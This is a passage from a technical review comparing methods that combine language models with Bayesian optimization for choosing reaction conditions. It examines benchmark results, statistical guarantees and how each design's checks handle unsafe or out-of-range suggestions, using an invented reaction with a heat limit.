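The optimizer can vary the reactants in all six datasets. This is unusual for a laboratory campaign, because a chemist who needs a particular product cannot switch to an easier starting material. Some of the language models' advantage may therefore come from prior knowledge of which reactants tend to react well. The reactants also vary in the Buchwald–Hartwig datasets used to test LLM-EI.

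Bayesian optimization still outperformed the language models on the Chan–Lam coupling, where the goal was to make much of one product and little of another. It is hard to tell why, because this was the only dataset with two objectives, but the chemistry is also less studied and each combination has about three measurements that can disagree. MacKnight and colleagues scored each combination by its worst measurement. When they used the average instead, some language models matched Bayesian optimization, and when they used the best measurement, some outperformed it. They suspect that the models give too much weight to a single good result. Several models improved when given the full Chan–Lam paper, although a paper about the reactions under test may reveal much of the answer.

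MacKnight and colleagues recommend language models for well-studied reactions with many categorical options and a small budget. They recommend Bayesian optimization for continuous variables, several objectives or unfamiliar chemistry.

### Suggestions that are not on the list

Unlike LLM-EI, LLM-GO can suggest combinations outside the list, because its language model writes out each one. MacKnight and colleagues tried to prevent this with function calling, in which the model is instructed to fill in each field of a form with a permitted value, but the models did not always do so. When a suggestion had no recorded result, the software entered "nan" (not a number) as the outcome, counted the suggestion against the budget and continued.

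Only a chart shows how often this happened, separately for each model and dataset. The "nan" entries also hide differences that matter for safety, since a misspelled ligand, a harmless but unlisted solvent, and a solvent heated far above its boiling point would all produce the same entry.

Repeated experiments show more clearly how well the models followed instructions. The prompt included an instruction never to suggest the same combination twice, but the software did not enforce it. Several models followed it well, but others repeated combinations often enough to hurt their results. The Bayesian optimizer never repeated a combination, because its software excluded those it had already tried. The same prompt also included an instruction to avoid infeasible experiments, and there is no reason to expect the models to follow that one more reliably.

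A laboratory can fix both problems by looking up each suggestion in the screened list and rejecting it if the row is missing or already used. If the software instead replaces an unlisted suggestion with the nearest row, the experiment stays within the limits, but the software must record the result under the row it ran. Otherwise a run at 80 °C could enter the history as a result for 90 °C.

### CARE: a program that ranks the rows

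*CARE* gives the language model a role between those in LLM-EI and LLM-GO. Liu, Kong and colleagues (2026) have GPT-5.4 write a short program that scores every untested row, and revise it as results arrive. A separate policy without a language model combines several conventional ranking methods to propose a default row. The program's top-scoring row, sometimes after an adjustment, becomes the alternative. A fixed rule called the gate then chooses between the two rows, mainly by how well the conventional methods support the alternative.

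Liu and colleagues ran 30 campaigns on each of eight tasks. Each campaign had five initial experiments and ten chosen ones. Seven tasks replayed recorded results, and the eighth, a Suzuki coupling, used yields from an emulator. CARE had the best average result on all eight. For four of the tasks, the table shows the gap between the best result found and the best on the list, as a percentage of the range of results.

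| Task | CARE | Conventional policy alone | Language model's program alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzuki coupling (emulated) | 0.8 | 10.3 | about 23 |
| Acid–amine coupling | 7.9 | 16.1 | 18.8 |
| Buchwald–Hartwig A | 1.2 | 8.7 | 5.4 |
| Direct arylation | 8.3 | 20.6 | 14.8 |

The program alone did worse than the conventional policy on two of these tasks and better on the other two, while the combination beat it on all four. The gate chose the alternative in 52 of 300 decisions on the Suzuki task and 36 of 300 on the acid–amine task. Accepting every eligible alternative made the results worse, so part of the gain came from selectively rejecting the language model's alternatives.

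The gate uses expected performance and does not account for hazards. CARE stays on the list because both of its candidates are existing rows. This holds only if the program can do nothing but score rows, since code written by a language model could in principle also edit the file that holds the list. Liu and colleagues run each program in a restricted environment and check that it gives every row a finite score, which stays the same if the rows are reordered. If a new program fails, CARE keeps an earlier valid one or uses the default row. As Liu and colleagues point out, these checks ensure that the program is well formed, but not that its chemistry is sound. For the safety envelope, restricting what the code can access matters more than how well it ranks the rows.

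### Whether language models respond to results

LLM-GO depends on a language model learning from the campaign's results. Gupta and colleagues tested whether an agent learns from results by running a task in two versions, one with true results and one with results shuffled among the genes. The agent had five rounds to find genes whose removal changes a cell in a chosen way, picking 128 genes per round from more than 18,000. The shuffled results carried no information about which genes worked.

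The table shows the average number of successful genes found with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model in the gene tests with published figures.

| Dataset | True results | Shuffled results |
|---|---|---|
| IL2 | 59.4 | 57.6 |
| IFNG | 78.8 | 79.4 |
| Carnevale | 43.8 | 42.0 |
| Sanchez | 31.6 | 33.8 |
| Sanchez Down | 51.8 | 57.6 |

True results gave no consistent benefit, and two small open models showed the same pattern. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the agent relied mainly on what the models already knew. Conventional methods generally beat the small models, and on IL2 a Gaussian process found about 148 successful genes. Claude still found more than the conventional methods on three of the five datasets, even though it gained nothing from the feedback. Prior knowledge can therefore produce a good score without learning during the campaign.

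The test does not settle how a language model would behave with a list of reaction conditions. A poor yield with one base is informative about every row containing that base, whereas a result for one gene may reveal little about thousands of others. Gupta and colleagues also counted successes, but an agent could change its choices in response to results without finding more successes. *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) describes the test more strictly, as whether shuffling the results changes the selections themselves. The system in that paper passes feedback through a surrogate and a feasibility check, where its effect can be measured, so it works around the model's weakness in using feedback without retesting it.

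CARE offers indirect evidence that a newer model can make some use of feedback, at least when it writes that feedback into a program. When GPT-5.4's programs chose rows without the conventional policy, rewriting the program as results arrived gave a better final result on three of the four tasks above than keeping the first version. On the fourth, the acid–amine coupling, rewriting made no difference to the final result and slowed the early search. The first version could also read new results, so the comparison measures the value of rewriting and is not a shuffle test.

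Suppose a laboratory lets a language model choose reaction conditions on its own and tells it to keep the peak temperature below 180 °C. After a measured peak of 175 °C, the model should choose milder conditions, but one that ignores feedback would continue towards hotter ones. LLM-EI avoids this problem for yield because its surrogate uses every result, and a surrogate for peak temperature could do the same for the heat limit.

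### What replayed datasets leave out

A fixed list keeps an experiment within the limits only if the software rejects any conditions not on the list and someone has screened the listed conditions for every relevant hazard. The replays do not test that screening.

Every recorded result comes from an experiment that somebody was willing to run, usually on a tiny scale. The Suzuki yields in LLM-GO came from a platform that screens reactions in nanomole amounts. A droplet that small loses its heat almost at once, while the same reaction in a large vessel could overheat if cooling fails. Chemists' approval of a list of conditions for a screening plate therefore doesn't extend to using those conditions in a reactor.

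A replay also has no outcome for an experiment outside the list. In LLM-GO, such a suggestion returns "nan" and uses up one turn. The replay cannot show whether a laboratory's software would reject the suggestion, a chemist would correct it, or a robot that had the solvent would run it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests did not model safety, reagent availability or results outside the listed rows.

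Researchers could still use replays to measure how often a language model proposes something dangerous. Checking a declared constraint requires no experiment. For example, the formula T + 83.3c gives 185 °C for suggestion A whether or not anyone has recorded its yield. Researchers could leave forbidden rows on the list, record every suggestion before the check, and count separately the misspellings, the harmless omissions and the violations of each rule. These counts would show how often the check has to catch each kind of error, but the check would still need testing on the software that controls the equipment.

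## LLAMBO and BORA: the language model writes the candidate points

When candidates come from a fixed list, an unacceptable suggestion is easy to recognize because it isn't on the list. Continuous variables such as temperature have no such list. In the designs below, a language model writes complete sets of conditions, such as 63.5 °C and 1.15 mol/L, and the software has to check each set against the allowed ranges and any declared constraints.

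The approach began with LLAMBO. *Large Language Models to Enhance Bayesian Optimization* (Liu, Astorga and colleagues, 2024) tested it on choosing settings for machine-learning programs. The paper has no chemistry experiments, but several of the chemistry papers above use LLAMBO as a baseline.

### How LLAMBO writes and scores candidates

LLAMBO first prompts the language model, GPT-3.5 in the experiments, with a description of the problem and asks for a few diverse and effective settings to use as a warm start.

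To get later candidates, the software shows the language model the past experiments with the result first and the settings second. It then adds a target result and leaves the settings blank for the model to fill in. For a yield, the target would be

target = best + α (best − worst)

where "best" and "worst" are the results so far. With a best yield of 70%, a worst of 20% and α = −0.1, the value in the main tests, the language model has to write conditions that would give 65%. Aiming below the best result may seem timid, but the average quality of the candidates fell when the target was better than anything observed. The software requests 20 candidates this way, each in a separate query.

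The same language model then predicts the result of each candidate ten times, with the past experiments in a different random order each time because the order affects the answer. The software uses the mean and standard deviation of the ten predictions to calculate each candidate's expected improvement, and runs the candidate with the highest expected improvement.

LLAMBO uses the language model as the surrogate instead of a Gaussian process, but the original paper's appendix shows that it makes the final choice with an ordinary acquisition function. Later papers describe this last step differently. For example, *Reproducibility Study of Large Language Model Bayesian Optimization* incorrectly says that the language model replaces the acquisition function too.

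Some of the confusion comes from simplified versions of LLAMBO. *LLINBO* distinguishes LLAMBO from "LLAMBO-light", in which the language model reads the past results and directly writes the next experiment. In the LGBO comparisons, LLAMBO had the same kind of surrogate and acquisition function as the other methods. A poor result for "LLAMBO" may therefore be weak evidence about the original procedure.

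In the original tests, LLAMBO had the lowest average regret across 50 tuning tasks, and its lead was clearest in the early trials. Half the tasks used private or synthetic datasets that GPT-3.5 could not have memorized. Every method began with the same five random settings, so the lead did not come from the warm start.

LLAMBO's predictions were more accurate than those of a Gaussian process, but its uncertainties were less reliable. The standard deviation of ten answers measures how much they differ, and similar answers can all be wrong. LLAMBO predicts only the objective, but if a laboratory used the same procedure to predict peak temperature, ten predictions for suggestion A (60 °C and 1.5 mol/L) might average 165 °C with a standard deviation of 5 °C. SafeOpt's pessimistic bound would then be 175 °C, and A would enter the safe set although its true peak is 185 °C.

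### What LLAMBO discards

Liu and colleagues report that 91.6% of the candidates generated with the full prompt were accepted for scoring, meaning that they lay within the search space and did not repeat an earlier point. The acceptance rate fell to 69.3% without the instructions on what kind of values to write. The paper does not separate repeats from points outside the ranges, so the rate of range violations alone is unknown.

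The prompt instructs the language model to avoid round numbers and the ends of the parameter ranges. This could hinder a chemistry campaign, where the best conditions often lie at the end of a range.

Suggestion B (90 °C and 1.0 mol/L) would fail this check because the temperature range ends at 80 °C. Suggestion A would pass because both its values are within range. The paper describes no such check for the warm start, so either suggestion could be among the first experiments.

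### Why ranking does not enforce a limit

The acquisition function chooses among the language model's candidates and can pass over bad ones, but it does not reliably protect the laboratory, because it only compares the candidates with one another. Suppose the language model writes four candidates for the invented reaction, and nobody has declared the heat limit to the software.

| Candidate | Expected improvement (points of yield) | Peak after a cooling failure |
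|---|---|---|
| 60 °C, 1.5 mol/L | 5 | 185 °C |
| 70 °C, 1.4 mol/L | 7 | 187 °C |
| 80 °C, 1.3 mol/L | 8 | 188 °C |
| 80 °C, 1.8 mol/L | 11 | 230 °C |

The software runs the last candidate, which is the most dangerous. Every other candidate on the list would also exceed 180 °C. The ranking step always selects the highest-scoring candidate, even when all of them are unacceptable, because it has no option to reject them all.

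As with the regions in ChemBOMAS, constrained expected improvement would still select a candidate even if none on the list were acceptable. An optimizer that searches the whole permitted region, as Gryffin does, can find a milder experiment that is missing from the list. With a written list, the software has to remove unacceptable candidates before ranking the rest, and it needs a rule for an empty list, such as requesting new candidates, switching to an ordinary optimizer or stopping.

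It is quite possible for all 20 candidates to be bad, because one language model generates them all from the same history and target. In LLAMBO, that model also scores them. If it is wrongly biased toward hot, concentrated conditions, it will probably generate such candidates and then predict high yields for them.

### BORA: when the language model takes over

LLAMBO queries the language model for every experiment, whereas BORA, a system from the University of Liverpool, does so mainly when an ordinary optimizer has stopped making progress. Cissé, Evangelopoulos and colleagues presented BORA at the IJCAI conference in 2025 in *Language-Based Bayesian Optimization Research Assistant (BORA)*.

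In BORA, the chemist first fills in an "experiment card" with the goal, the variables, their ranges and any constraints. The language model uses the card to write five starting experiments, and a Gaussian process learns from the results. BORA then works in one of three modes.

| Mode | Condition | Who writes the points | Who selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step | Progress continues, or uncertainty is low | The optimizer | Expected improvement picks one |
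| Assisted choice | Progress has stalled and uncertainty is moderate | The optimizer writes five | The language model picks two |
| Takeover | Progress has stalled and uncertainty is high | The language model | Nobody: every valid point goes ahead |

BORA measures uncertainty as the average standard deviation of the Gaussian process at 5,000 fixed points. It compares this average with the largest standard deviation recorded at any of those points so far. Uncertainty counts as low if the average is below 30% of that maximum and high if it is above 50%. Even when uncertainty is high, BORA calls the language model only if progress has also stalled.

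In BORA, progress has stalled when none of the last m steps raised the best result by at least 5%. The starting value of m is 2√d, rounded up, where d is the number of variables. With ten variables, m starts at seven.

Each intervention lasts one step, and then the software repeats the same tests. Control returns to the ordinary optimizer once a recent step has improved the best result by 5% or uncertainty is low.

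### A trust score based on results alone

BORA also adjusts m according to how well the language model has done. An intervention scores 1 if it beats the best result so far. Otherwise its score is

1 / (1 + e^(−r/|best|))

where r is the intervention's best result minus the previous best, and so is zero or negative. The trust score is the average of the last three intervention scores, with a first entry of 0.9 before any intervention. BORA multiplies the change in trust by 15, rounds down, and subtracts the result from m.

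For example, if the best hydrogen production rate is 16 µmol/h and the language model's best suggestion reaches 12, r/|best| is −0.25 and the score is 0.44. Trust falls from 0.90 to 0.67, and m rises from 7 to 11, so the optimizer runs four more steps before the next intervention. For a quantity that cannot be negative, such as yield, even a suggestion that produces nothing scores 0.27.

This mechanism limits wasted experiments, but the score does not account for danger. If the language model suggests A and its yield is the best so far, the intervention scores 1, even though a cooling failure would have let the mixture reach 185 °C. After earlier unsuccessful suggestions, that success raises the trust score and can lead the optimizer to call the language model again sooner.

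The takeover mode also gives the language model the most freedom when the surrogate's predictions are most uncertain. The acquisition function never scores the points the language model proposes. A laboratory that was also learning a limit on peak temperature would therefore have to check these points against the safe set in a separate step.

### How BORA performed

Cissé and colleagues compared BORA with six other methods on six problems, with 105 experiments per run and ten runs per problem. The language model was GPT-4o-mini, which is small and inexpensive. Two problems were mathematical functions with 10 and 15 variables. The other four simulated a solar panel, a game of pétanque, sugar beet growth and hydrogen production.

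The hydrogen problem is the only one from chemistry. Its ten variables are the amounts of a solid photocatalyst and nine liquids, including dyes, surfactants and sodium hydroxide solution. The liquids must total no more than 5 mL to fit in the vial. An earlier project measured the real reaction with a mobile robot, and the benchmark takes its results from a Gaussian process fitted to 1,119 of those measurements.

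The baselines included random search, two versions of ordinary Bayesian optimization, and LAEA, which combines a language model with an evolutionary algorithm. The other two, ColaBO and HypBO, accept input from a human expert at the start. ColaBO takes one guess about the best conditions, and HypBO takes regions the expert considers promising. GPT-4o-mini supplied this input in place of an expert, except that HypBO received chemists' prior knowledge for the hydrogen problem.

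BORA did best overall. On the hydrogen problem, its cumulative regret was 47% lower than ColaBO's. Across the six problems, its advantage over HypBO was statistically significant (p = 0.02). It also beat ColaBO on five of the six, but that advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.20).

Six problems is a small sample for such a test. Winning on all six gives a one-sided p-value of 1/64, or about 0.016, and a two-sided p-value of 0.031. The two-sided value would not meet the 0.025 threshold that a standard correction sets for two comparisons.

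The size of the benefit also depends on the problem. One mathematical function has its best point where every variable equals 1, and BORA's starting points almost always came close to it because the language model tends to try special values such as the centre. Real reactions don't offer this shortcut. For the hydrogen problem, GPT-4o-mini's training data may have included the robot study, which was published in 2020.

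With the language model alone choosing the points, the search improved quickly at first and then made little progress. BORA, which also takes ordinary Bayesian optimization steps, reached a best hydrogen production rate up to 67% higher, so those steps contributed much of the final result.

### BORA's check on each suggestion

Before running any point from the language model, BORA checks that it lies within the allowed ranges, satisfies the constraints on the experiment card and does not repeat an earlier experiment.

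BORA handles invalid points differently depending on the stage. If one appears among the starting experiments, BORA replaces it with a random point. Later, it prompts the language model to correct its answer and allows three attempts. If all three fail, it skips the intervention and takes an ordinary Bayesian optimization step. The developers describe invalid suggestions as rare but give no count.

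B fails this check because of its temperature. A fails only if the card includes the heat limit in a form the software can calculate. The card for the hydrogen problem states the 5 mL rule as a sentence, which a language model can read, but the software needs the sum as a formula. If a chemist wrote "avoid conditions that could overheat" and nobody supplied a formula, the language model would receive the warning, but A would still pass the check.

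In the assisted mode, the language model is supposed to copy two of the optimizer's five points. The listed conditions do not require its points to match any of those five, so a point with a miscopied number could pass if it fell within the ranges and met the constraints.

The check compares only numbers, so it cannot detect when the language model gets the units wrong. In one recorded comment on the hydrogen problem, the model describes the best mixture as containing L-cysteine at 1.50 g/L. But the setting was 1.50 mL of a 100 g/L solution. If the final mixture fills 5 mL, the concentration is 30 g/L, or 20 times the stated value. The card had given the range as 0 to 5 with no unit, and 1.50 is within that range under either reading.

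### Reasoning BO: the optimizer writes and the language model selects

In *Reasoning BO*, Yang, Ge and colleagues (2025) use a design close to BORA's assisted mode. The language model writes only the starting experiments. In each later round, the optimizer proposes five candidates and the language model picks three. They avoided having the model write candidates throughout because it might recall published answers or invent harmful ones.

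The language model gives each of its hypotheses a confidence score, and the system keeps the starting points with high scores. After each round, one agent extracts claims from the model's reasoning and checks them with web searches, database queries or code. Other agents put the verified claims into a standard format and save them in a searchable text database and a graph of linked facts. The system retrieves relevant entries in later rounds.

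Yang and colleagues note that invented suggestions may violate constraints and compromise safety. Their confidence filter does not prevent this, because a language model can assign high confidence to A without calculating its peak temperature. The checks on stored claims happen too late to screen the starting experiments. They may also miss an error about an unfamiliar reaction, for which no web page gives the heat released. If a false note that the reaction is mild is stored, it could influence every later choice.

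The main text does not mention any check that the starting points fall within the ranges, so A and B could both be first experiments. After that, the optimizer's five candidates cannot include B if the temperature range ends at 80 °C, but they can include A unless the optimizer applies the heat limit.

Errors can also enter through the ranges themselves. The chemist describes the experiment in ordinary language, and the language model helps turn this description into the search space. If the chemist writes "no hotter than 80 °C" and the model sets the range at 20 to 90 °C, B becomes an allowed candidate, and a later check against that range would approve it. The chemist therefore needs to review the converted ranges before the first experiment.

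### Results on published reactions

Reasoning BO's chemistry tests used published data on three reactions. Each run had up to 30 experiments, in rounds of three, and the results are averages over ten runs. The main language model was QwQ-Plus, a reasoning model from the Qwen series. The table gives the first-round and fifth-round scores for Reasoning BO and ordinary Bayesian optimization.

| Reaction | Reasoning BO | Ordinary optimization |
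|---|---|---|
| Direct arylation | 60.1 → 71.2 | 43.6 → 55.9 |
| Suzuki coupling | 67.9 → 73.4 | 62.3 → 60.3 |
| Thiol–imine reaction | 1.54 → 2.07 | 1.45 → 1.70 |

Reasoning BO led on all three, but the size of its initial lead on the arylation is uncertain. The abstract reports a yield of 60.7%, compared with 25.2% for "traditional BO". In the paper's results table, however, 25.2% is the yield for CMA-ES, an evolutionary method, and ordinary Bayesian optimization has 43.6%. Elsewhere, the text gives first-round yields of 66.1% and 21.6%. The lead therefore ranges from about 16 to 44 points, depending on which figures are used.

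The final yield on the arylation was 94.4% with Reasoning BO and 76.6% with ordinary optimization. The paper reports this as a 23.3% increase, which is relative; the absolute difference is about 18 percentage points.

When a further test swapped the starting points, ordinary optimization did better with the language model's experiments, but Reasoning BO still beat it from the same start. This suggests that both the warm start and the later selection helped. The arylation data were already public, so the starting points could have come partly from recall, a risk that Yang and colleagues tried to avoid in later rounds.

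### What each treatment does to suggestions A and B

The three systems handle points outside the ranges differently. None of the papers describes moving such a point to the nearest allowed value, a common repair in optimization software. The table assumes that the software checks only the ranges.

| Treatment | Where it applies | Suggestion B (90 °C, 1.0 mol/L) | Suggestion A (60 °C, 1.5 mol/L) |
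|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the point | LLAMBO's later candidates | Never scored | Passes |
| Delete it and substitute a random point | BORA's starting experiments | A random experiment runs instead | Passes |
| Ask the language model again | BORA's interventions | Up to three attempts, then an ordinary step | Passes |
| Move it to the nearest allowed value | None of the three | Becomes 80 °C and 1.0 mol/L | Unchanged |
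| No check described | Starting experiments in LLAMBO and Reasoning BO | May run | May run |

A always passes the range check unchanged because its values are within the allowed ranges. If the check also included the heat limit, the first three treatments would stop A too.

Deleting B is the simplest treatment, but its replacement may be worse. B's peak temperature is 173 °C, which is below the heat limit. About 29% of the rectangle is above that limit, so a random substitute has about a 29% chance of breaking it. Asking the language model for another point has a similar weakness. If the new prompt includes only the fact that 90 °C is too hot, the model might lower the temperature to 80 °C and raise the concentration to 1.3 mol/L to compensate. That point is within both ranges, but its peak temperature is 188 °C.

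Moving B works well here. The new point, at 80 °C and 1.0 mol/L, has a peak of 163 °C, which is 17 °C below the heat limit.

The same repair can also create a hazard. Suppose the language model suggests 10 °C and 2.0 mol/L, choosing a low temperature because the mixture is concentrated. The peak would be an acceptable 177 °C, but the suggested temperature is below the 20 °C minimum. Raising it to 20 °C would bring the peak to a hazardous 187 °C, and a chemist who approved the original suggestion would not have reviewed the new one.

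Rounding can have the same effect. In the hydrogen benchmark, the developers adapted the baselines' random points by scaling the liquids to fit the 5 mL limit and then converting each amount to a multiple of 0.25 mL. Scaled amounts of 1.65, 1.65 and 1.70 mL would total exactly 5 mL, but rounding each to the nearest multiple would give three portions of 1.75 mL, or 5.25 mL in total, which is over the limit. Rounding down would avoid this. With any repair method, the final check before a point is sent to the equipment has to come after the repair.

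## LLINBO: a statistical model that accepts or rejects suggestions

When BORA's language model takes over, the software runs every valid point the model proposes without scoring it with an acquisition function. *LLINBO* describes three ways to give a statistical model more influence over which conditions are tested. In each round, the language model suggests one set of conditions, and an ordinary optimizer chooses another by maximizing the upper confidence bound of a Gaussian process. The three variants combine the two points differently.

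| Variant | How the software decides | When the suggestion itself runs |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | It tosses a coin, weighted more towards the optimizer as the campaign goes on | Whenever the coin favours it |
| Justify | It compares the suggestion's score with the best available score | When the score is close enough |
| Constrained | It adjusts the surrogate as if the suggestion were good, and the optimizer then chooses | Only if the optimizer picks the same point |

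All three limit how much efficiency bad advice can cost in the long run, but none of them considers whether a suggestion is dangerous.

### Transient: a weighted coin toss

In round t of a campaign of n experiments, Transient runs the optimizer's point with probability p and the language model's point otherwise. In the simulations, the developers used

p = min(t²/n, 1)

With n = 100, the language model's chance of choosing the experiment falls as follows.

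| Experiment | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 99% | 91% | 75% | 51% | 19% | 0% |

The chances for the first nine experiments add up to 9 − 285/100 = 6.15, so on average about six experiments come straight from the language model, all among the first nine. Shorter campaigns have fewer such experiments, but these make up a larger share of the total. With n = 20, the expected number is 2.5, or one experiment in eight.

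The toss doesn't depend on what the language model suggests or on how its earlier suggestions turned out. If the model suggested A (60 °C and 1.5 mol/L), or something equally hot and concentrated, in every round, about six runs would exceed the heat limit of 180 °C with n = 100. The chance that the toss rejects the model's suggestion all nine times is about one in 7.6 million. If the laboratory has declared the heat limit but the software applies it only while searching for the optimizer's point, each run that exceeds the limit is a leak.

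### Justify: accepting a point that might be good

Justify scores the suggestion with the same upper confidence bound that the optimizer uses for its own point. It accepts the suggestion if

UCB(suggestion) ≥ UCB(best candidate) − ψ

where ψ is a tolerance. Otherwise it runs the optimizer's candidate.

For example, if yields are written as fractions, the best score is 0.95 and the tolerance is 0.10, a suggestion needs a score of at least 0.85. With a multiplier of 2, two suggestions might compare as follows.

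| Suggestion | Predicted yield | Standard deviation | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplored | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 + 0.40 = 0.90 | Accept |
| Well measured | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.70 + 0.04 = 0.74 | Reject |

Justify rejects the point with the higher predicted yield. This makes sense for a search because the laboratory already knows that the well-measured point yields about 70%, while the unexplored one could yield close to 90%.

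In the simulations, the tolerance in round t was the surrogate's initial standard deviation at the language model's first suggestion, divided by t. If that standard deviation is 0.20, the tolerance is 0.10 in the second round and 0.02 in the tenth. The unexplored point, which scored 0.90, would pass in the second round but fail in the tenth if the best score were still 0.95.

### Why uncertainty helps a suggestion here and hurts it in SafeOpt

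SafeOpt treats uncertainty the opposite way, running only conditions whose pessimistic estimate meets the limit. In the invented reaction, a mild experiment at 50 °C and 1.2 mol/L has a true peak of 150 °C after a cooling failure. The table shows invented predictions for this experiment before and after the laboratory has run similar conditions. The best score is still 0.95 and the tolerance 0.10.

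| | Before similar runs | After similar runs |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted yield and standard deviation | 0.50 and 0.20 | 0.55 and 0.05 |
| Justify (needs at least 0.85) | 0.90, accepted | 0.65, rejected |
| Predicted peak and standard deviation | 160 and 15 °C | 151 and 4 °C |
| SafeOpt (needs at most 180 °C) | 190 °C, excluded | 159 °C, admitted |

Justify would accept the experiment while the laboratory knows little about it, and reject it once there is good evidence that it is safe but mediocre.

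The consequence is more serious for suggestion A. If nobody has run anything similar, its predicted yield might also be 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.20, and Justify would then accept it despite its peak of 185 °C, which isn't part of the score.

A Gaussian process can also score points outside the declared ranges. Uncertainty usually grows with distance from past experiments, so suggestion B, at 90 °C, could score well because nobody has worked at that temperature. The software therefore has to enforce the ranges before the comparison.

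Rejecting a suggestion doesn't prevent the experiment from exceeding the heat limit either. When Justify rejects a suggestion, it runs the optimizer's candidate instead, which was chosen using the same kind of score. If the software doesn't apply the heat limit, that candidate could be the hottest, most concentrated corner of the rectangle.

### Constrained: a suggestion as a temporary clue

The Constrained method uses the language model's suggestion to decide where the surrogate should predict higher yields. The software draws many possible yields for the suggested conditions from the surrogate's prediction and keeps those consistent with the suggestion being good. It then adds each one separately to the real data, which gives a set of slightly different surrogates.

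Suppose the surrogate predicts a yield of 60% at the suggested point, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the software keeps only draws of at least 70%. About 16% of the draws survive, and they average about 75%. The surrogates then predict yields as though someone had measured roughly 75% there, and their predictions for similar conditions also rise.

The optimizer calculates an upper confidence bound from the average prediction of these surrogates. The uncertainty term combines the variance within each surrogate with the variance between their predictions. The optimizer then picks the highest-scoring point in the whole search space, which may not be the suggested one.

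The simulations used 10,000/t² draws in round t. If 16% survived, about 1,600 would remain in the first round and 16 in the tenth. The developers recommend using fewer draws as real data accumulate and the surrogate becomes more reliable.

Like ChemBOMAS, Constrained treats invented yields as data, but the language model supplies only the location, and the surrogate supplies the values. The software also uses the invented yields for only one decision and returns to the real measurements in the next round, so false evidence cannot accumulate.

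Constrained is also the easiest variant to keep within limits, because the optimizer makes every choice after the starting points. If it searches only permitted conditions, neither A nor B can be the next experiment. But a laboratory should not apply the same adjustment to a surrogate for peak temperature, because even a temporarily false prediction could add unsafe conditions to the safe set.

### What the theorems promise

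Each variant comes with a theorem that cumulative regret grows more slowly than the number of experiments, for common kernels and with high probability. The theorems make no assumption about the quality of the suggestions, so they hold even if an adversary writes them. (LGBO's regret bound, by contrast, gets looser when the language model is confidently wrong.) For Transient and Justify, the bound grows in proportion to

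B√n + β√(nγ)

B and γ have the same meanings as in the SafeOpt theorem. The multiplier β is large enough that, with high probability, the true yield is within β standard deviations of the prediction everywhere in the search space.

The argument for Justify takes only a few steps. The best possible yield cannot exceed the highest upper confidence bound. An accepted suggestion has a bound at most ψ below that, and its true yield is at most 2β standard deviations below its own bound. The regret of one accepted experiment is therefore at most

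ψ + 2βs(x)

With β = 2, the limit for the unexplored suggestion above is 0.10 + 0.80 = 0.90, so the theorem allows the experiment to be almost worthless. Such poor results cannot continue indefinitely, because each run lowers the uncertainty around the conditions tested. The standard deviations over the campaign sum to at most √(4(n + 2)γ). If the tolerance also shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t, the average regret falls towards zero.

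The argument for Transient is that each experiment the language model chooses can lose only a limited amount of yield, so the total loss from its choices depends on how many it makes. In the proof, its chance of choosing experiment t is proportional to 1/t, so the expected number of its choices in n experiments grows like the logarithm of n. The schedule in the simulations gives about two-thirds of √n choices, which grows faster but still slowly enough for the average regret to fall to zero.

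Constrained needs wider confidence bounds to allow for the invented values. Its theorem at least doubles the main terms of the multiplier and adds a term that depends on the number of draws.

LLINBO calls these "no-harm" guarantees, referring to how regret grows over a long campaign. In a campaign of 20 experiments, bad suggestions can still waste the two or three experiments that Transient gives to the language model.

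### The assumption that suggestions are within the search space

All these arguments assume that every suggestion lies in the search space, but the theorems do not guarantee this. The confidence bounds hold only for points inside the space, and regret compares each experiment with the best point inside it.

If the software ran suggestion B at 90 °C, the yield could exceed the best permitted one. For example, a yield of 93% against a permitted best of 90% would give a regret of −3 points, so breaking the constraint would improve the optimizer's measured performance.

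The prompts in *LLINBO* include the variables' ranges. In the mathematical tests, the prompt gives the range of every variable as 0 to 1. One prompt for tuning machine-learning programs also requires each value to be strictly within its range, and one for 3D printing calls for values that "respect the allowed ranges and increments".

The software enforces the ranges by projecting an out-of-range suggestion onto the search space, which for a rectangle of ranges means moving it to the nearest allowed point. This satisfies the theorems' assumption, but it leaves A unchanged and can push an acceptable peak over the heat limit, as in the earlier example of 10 °C and 2.0 mol/L.

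In the simulations, the language model also proposed as many starting points as there were variables, and these ran without a coin toss or a comparison of scores. With six variables, these starting points and the six or so later experiments expected under Transient make about 12 experiments chosen directly by the language model in a campaign of 100 rounds.

### Adding a constraint check

A laboratory could add its constraints to LLINBO without changing the rest of the method. After projecting a suggestion onto the ranges, the software would test it against every declared constraint. A suggestion that passed would go on to the coin toss or the comparison of scores. If a suggestion failed, the software would run the optimizer's point instead.

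The optimizer's own search must follow the same rule as the language model's suggestions. Suppose the forbidden corner, at 80 °C and 2.0 mol/L, scores 1.05 and the best permitted candidate scores 0.95. With a tolerance of 0.10, the threshold should be 0.85, so a permitted suggestion that scores 0.90 should pass. But if the optimizer searches the whole rectangle, the threshold rises to 0.95. Justify would then reject the permitted suggestion and run the forbidden corner, where the peak is 247 °C.

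The regret theorems for Transient and Justify still apply under declared constraints if the search space is the permitted region and regret compares each run with the best permitted one. Replacing a forbidden suggestion with the optimizer's point doesn't invalidate the theorems, because they hold for any suggestion inside that region, including the optimizer's point.

A learned constraint is harder to add. The laboratory could fit a separate surrogate to the peak temperature and let both the language model and the optimizer choose only from SafeOpt's current safe set. The safety part of SafeOpt's theorem would still hold under its assumptions, because it covers any choice from that set. The regret theorems would no longer apply directly, since the best conditions may lie outside the set. The search might also stop too early, because an upper confidence bound on yield does not account for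 whether an experiment would enlarge the safe set. The laboratory would have to reserve some runs for enlarging it.

The starting points would need the same checks, and the chemist would still have to supply SafeOpt's initial safe set.

### Simulations

The first tests of LLINBO used six standard mathematical functions: four with two variables, one with four and one with six. Each campaign had ten experiments per variable and was repeated ten times. GPT-3.5-turbo, which is much weaker than current models, supplied the suggestions through LLAMBO-light, the simplified version of LLAMBO.

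LLAMBO and LLAMBO-light did worst. Their regret often stopped falling, especially with more variables. The three LLINBO variants outperformed both methods and ordinary Bayesian optimization on all six functions. Their lead over ordinary Bayesian optimization was clearest early and shrank as data accumulated.

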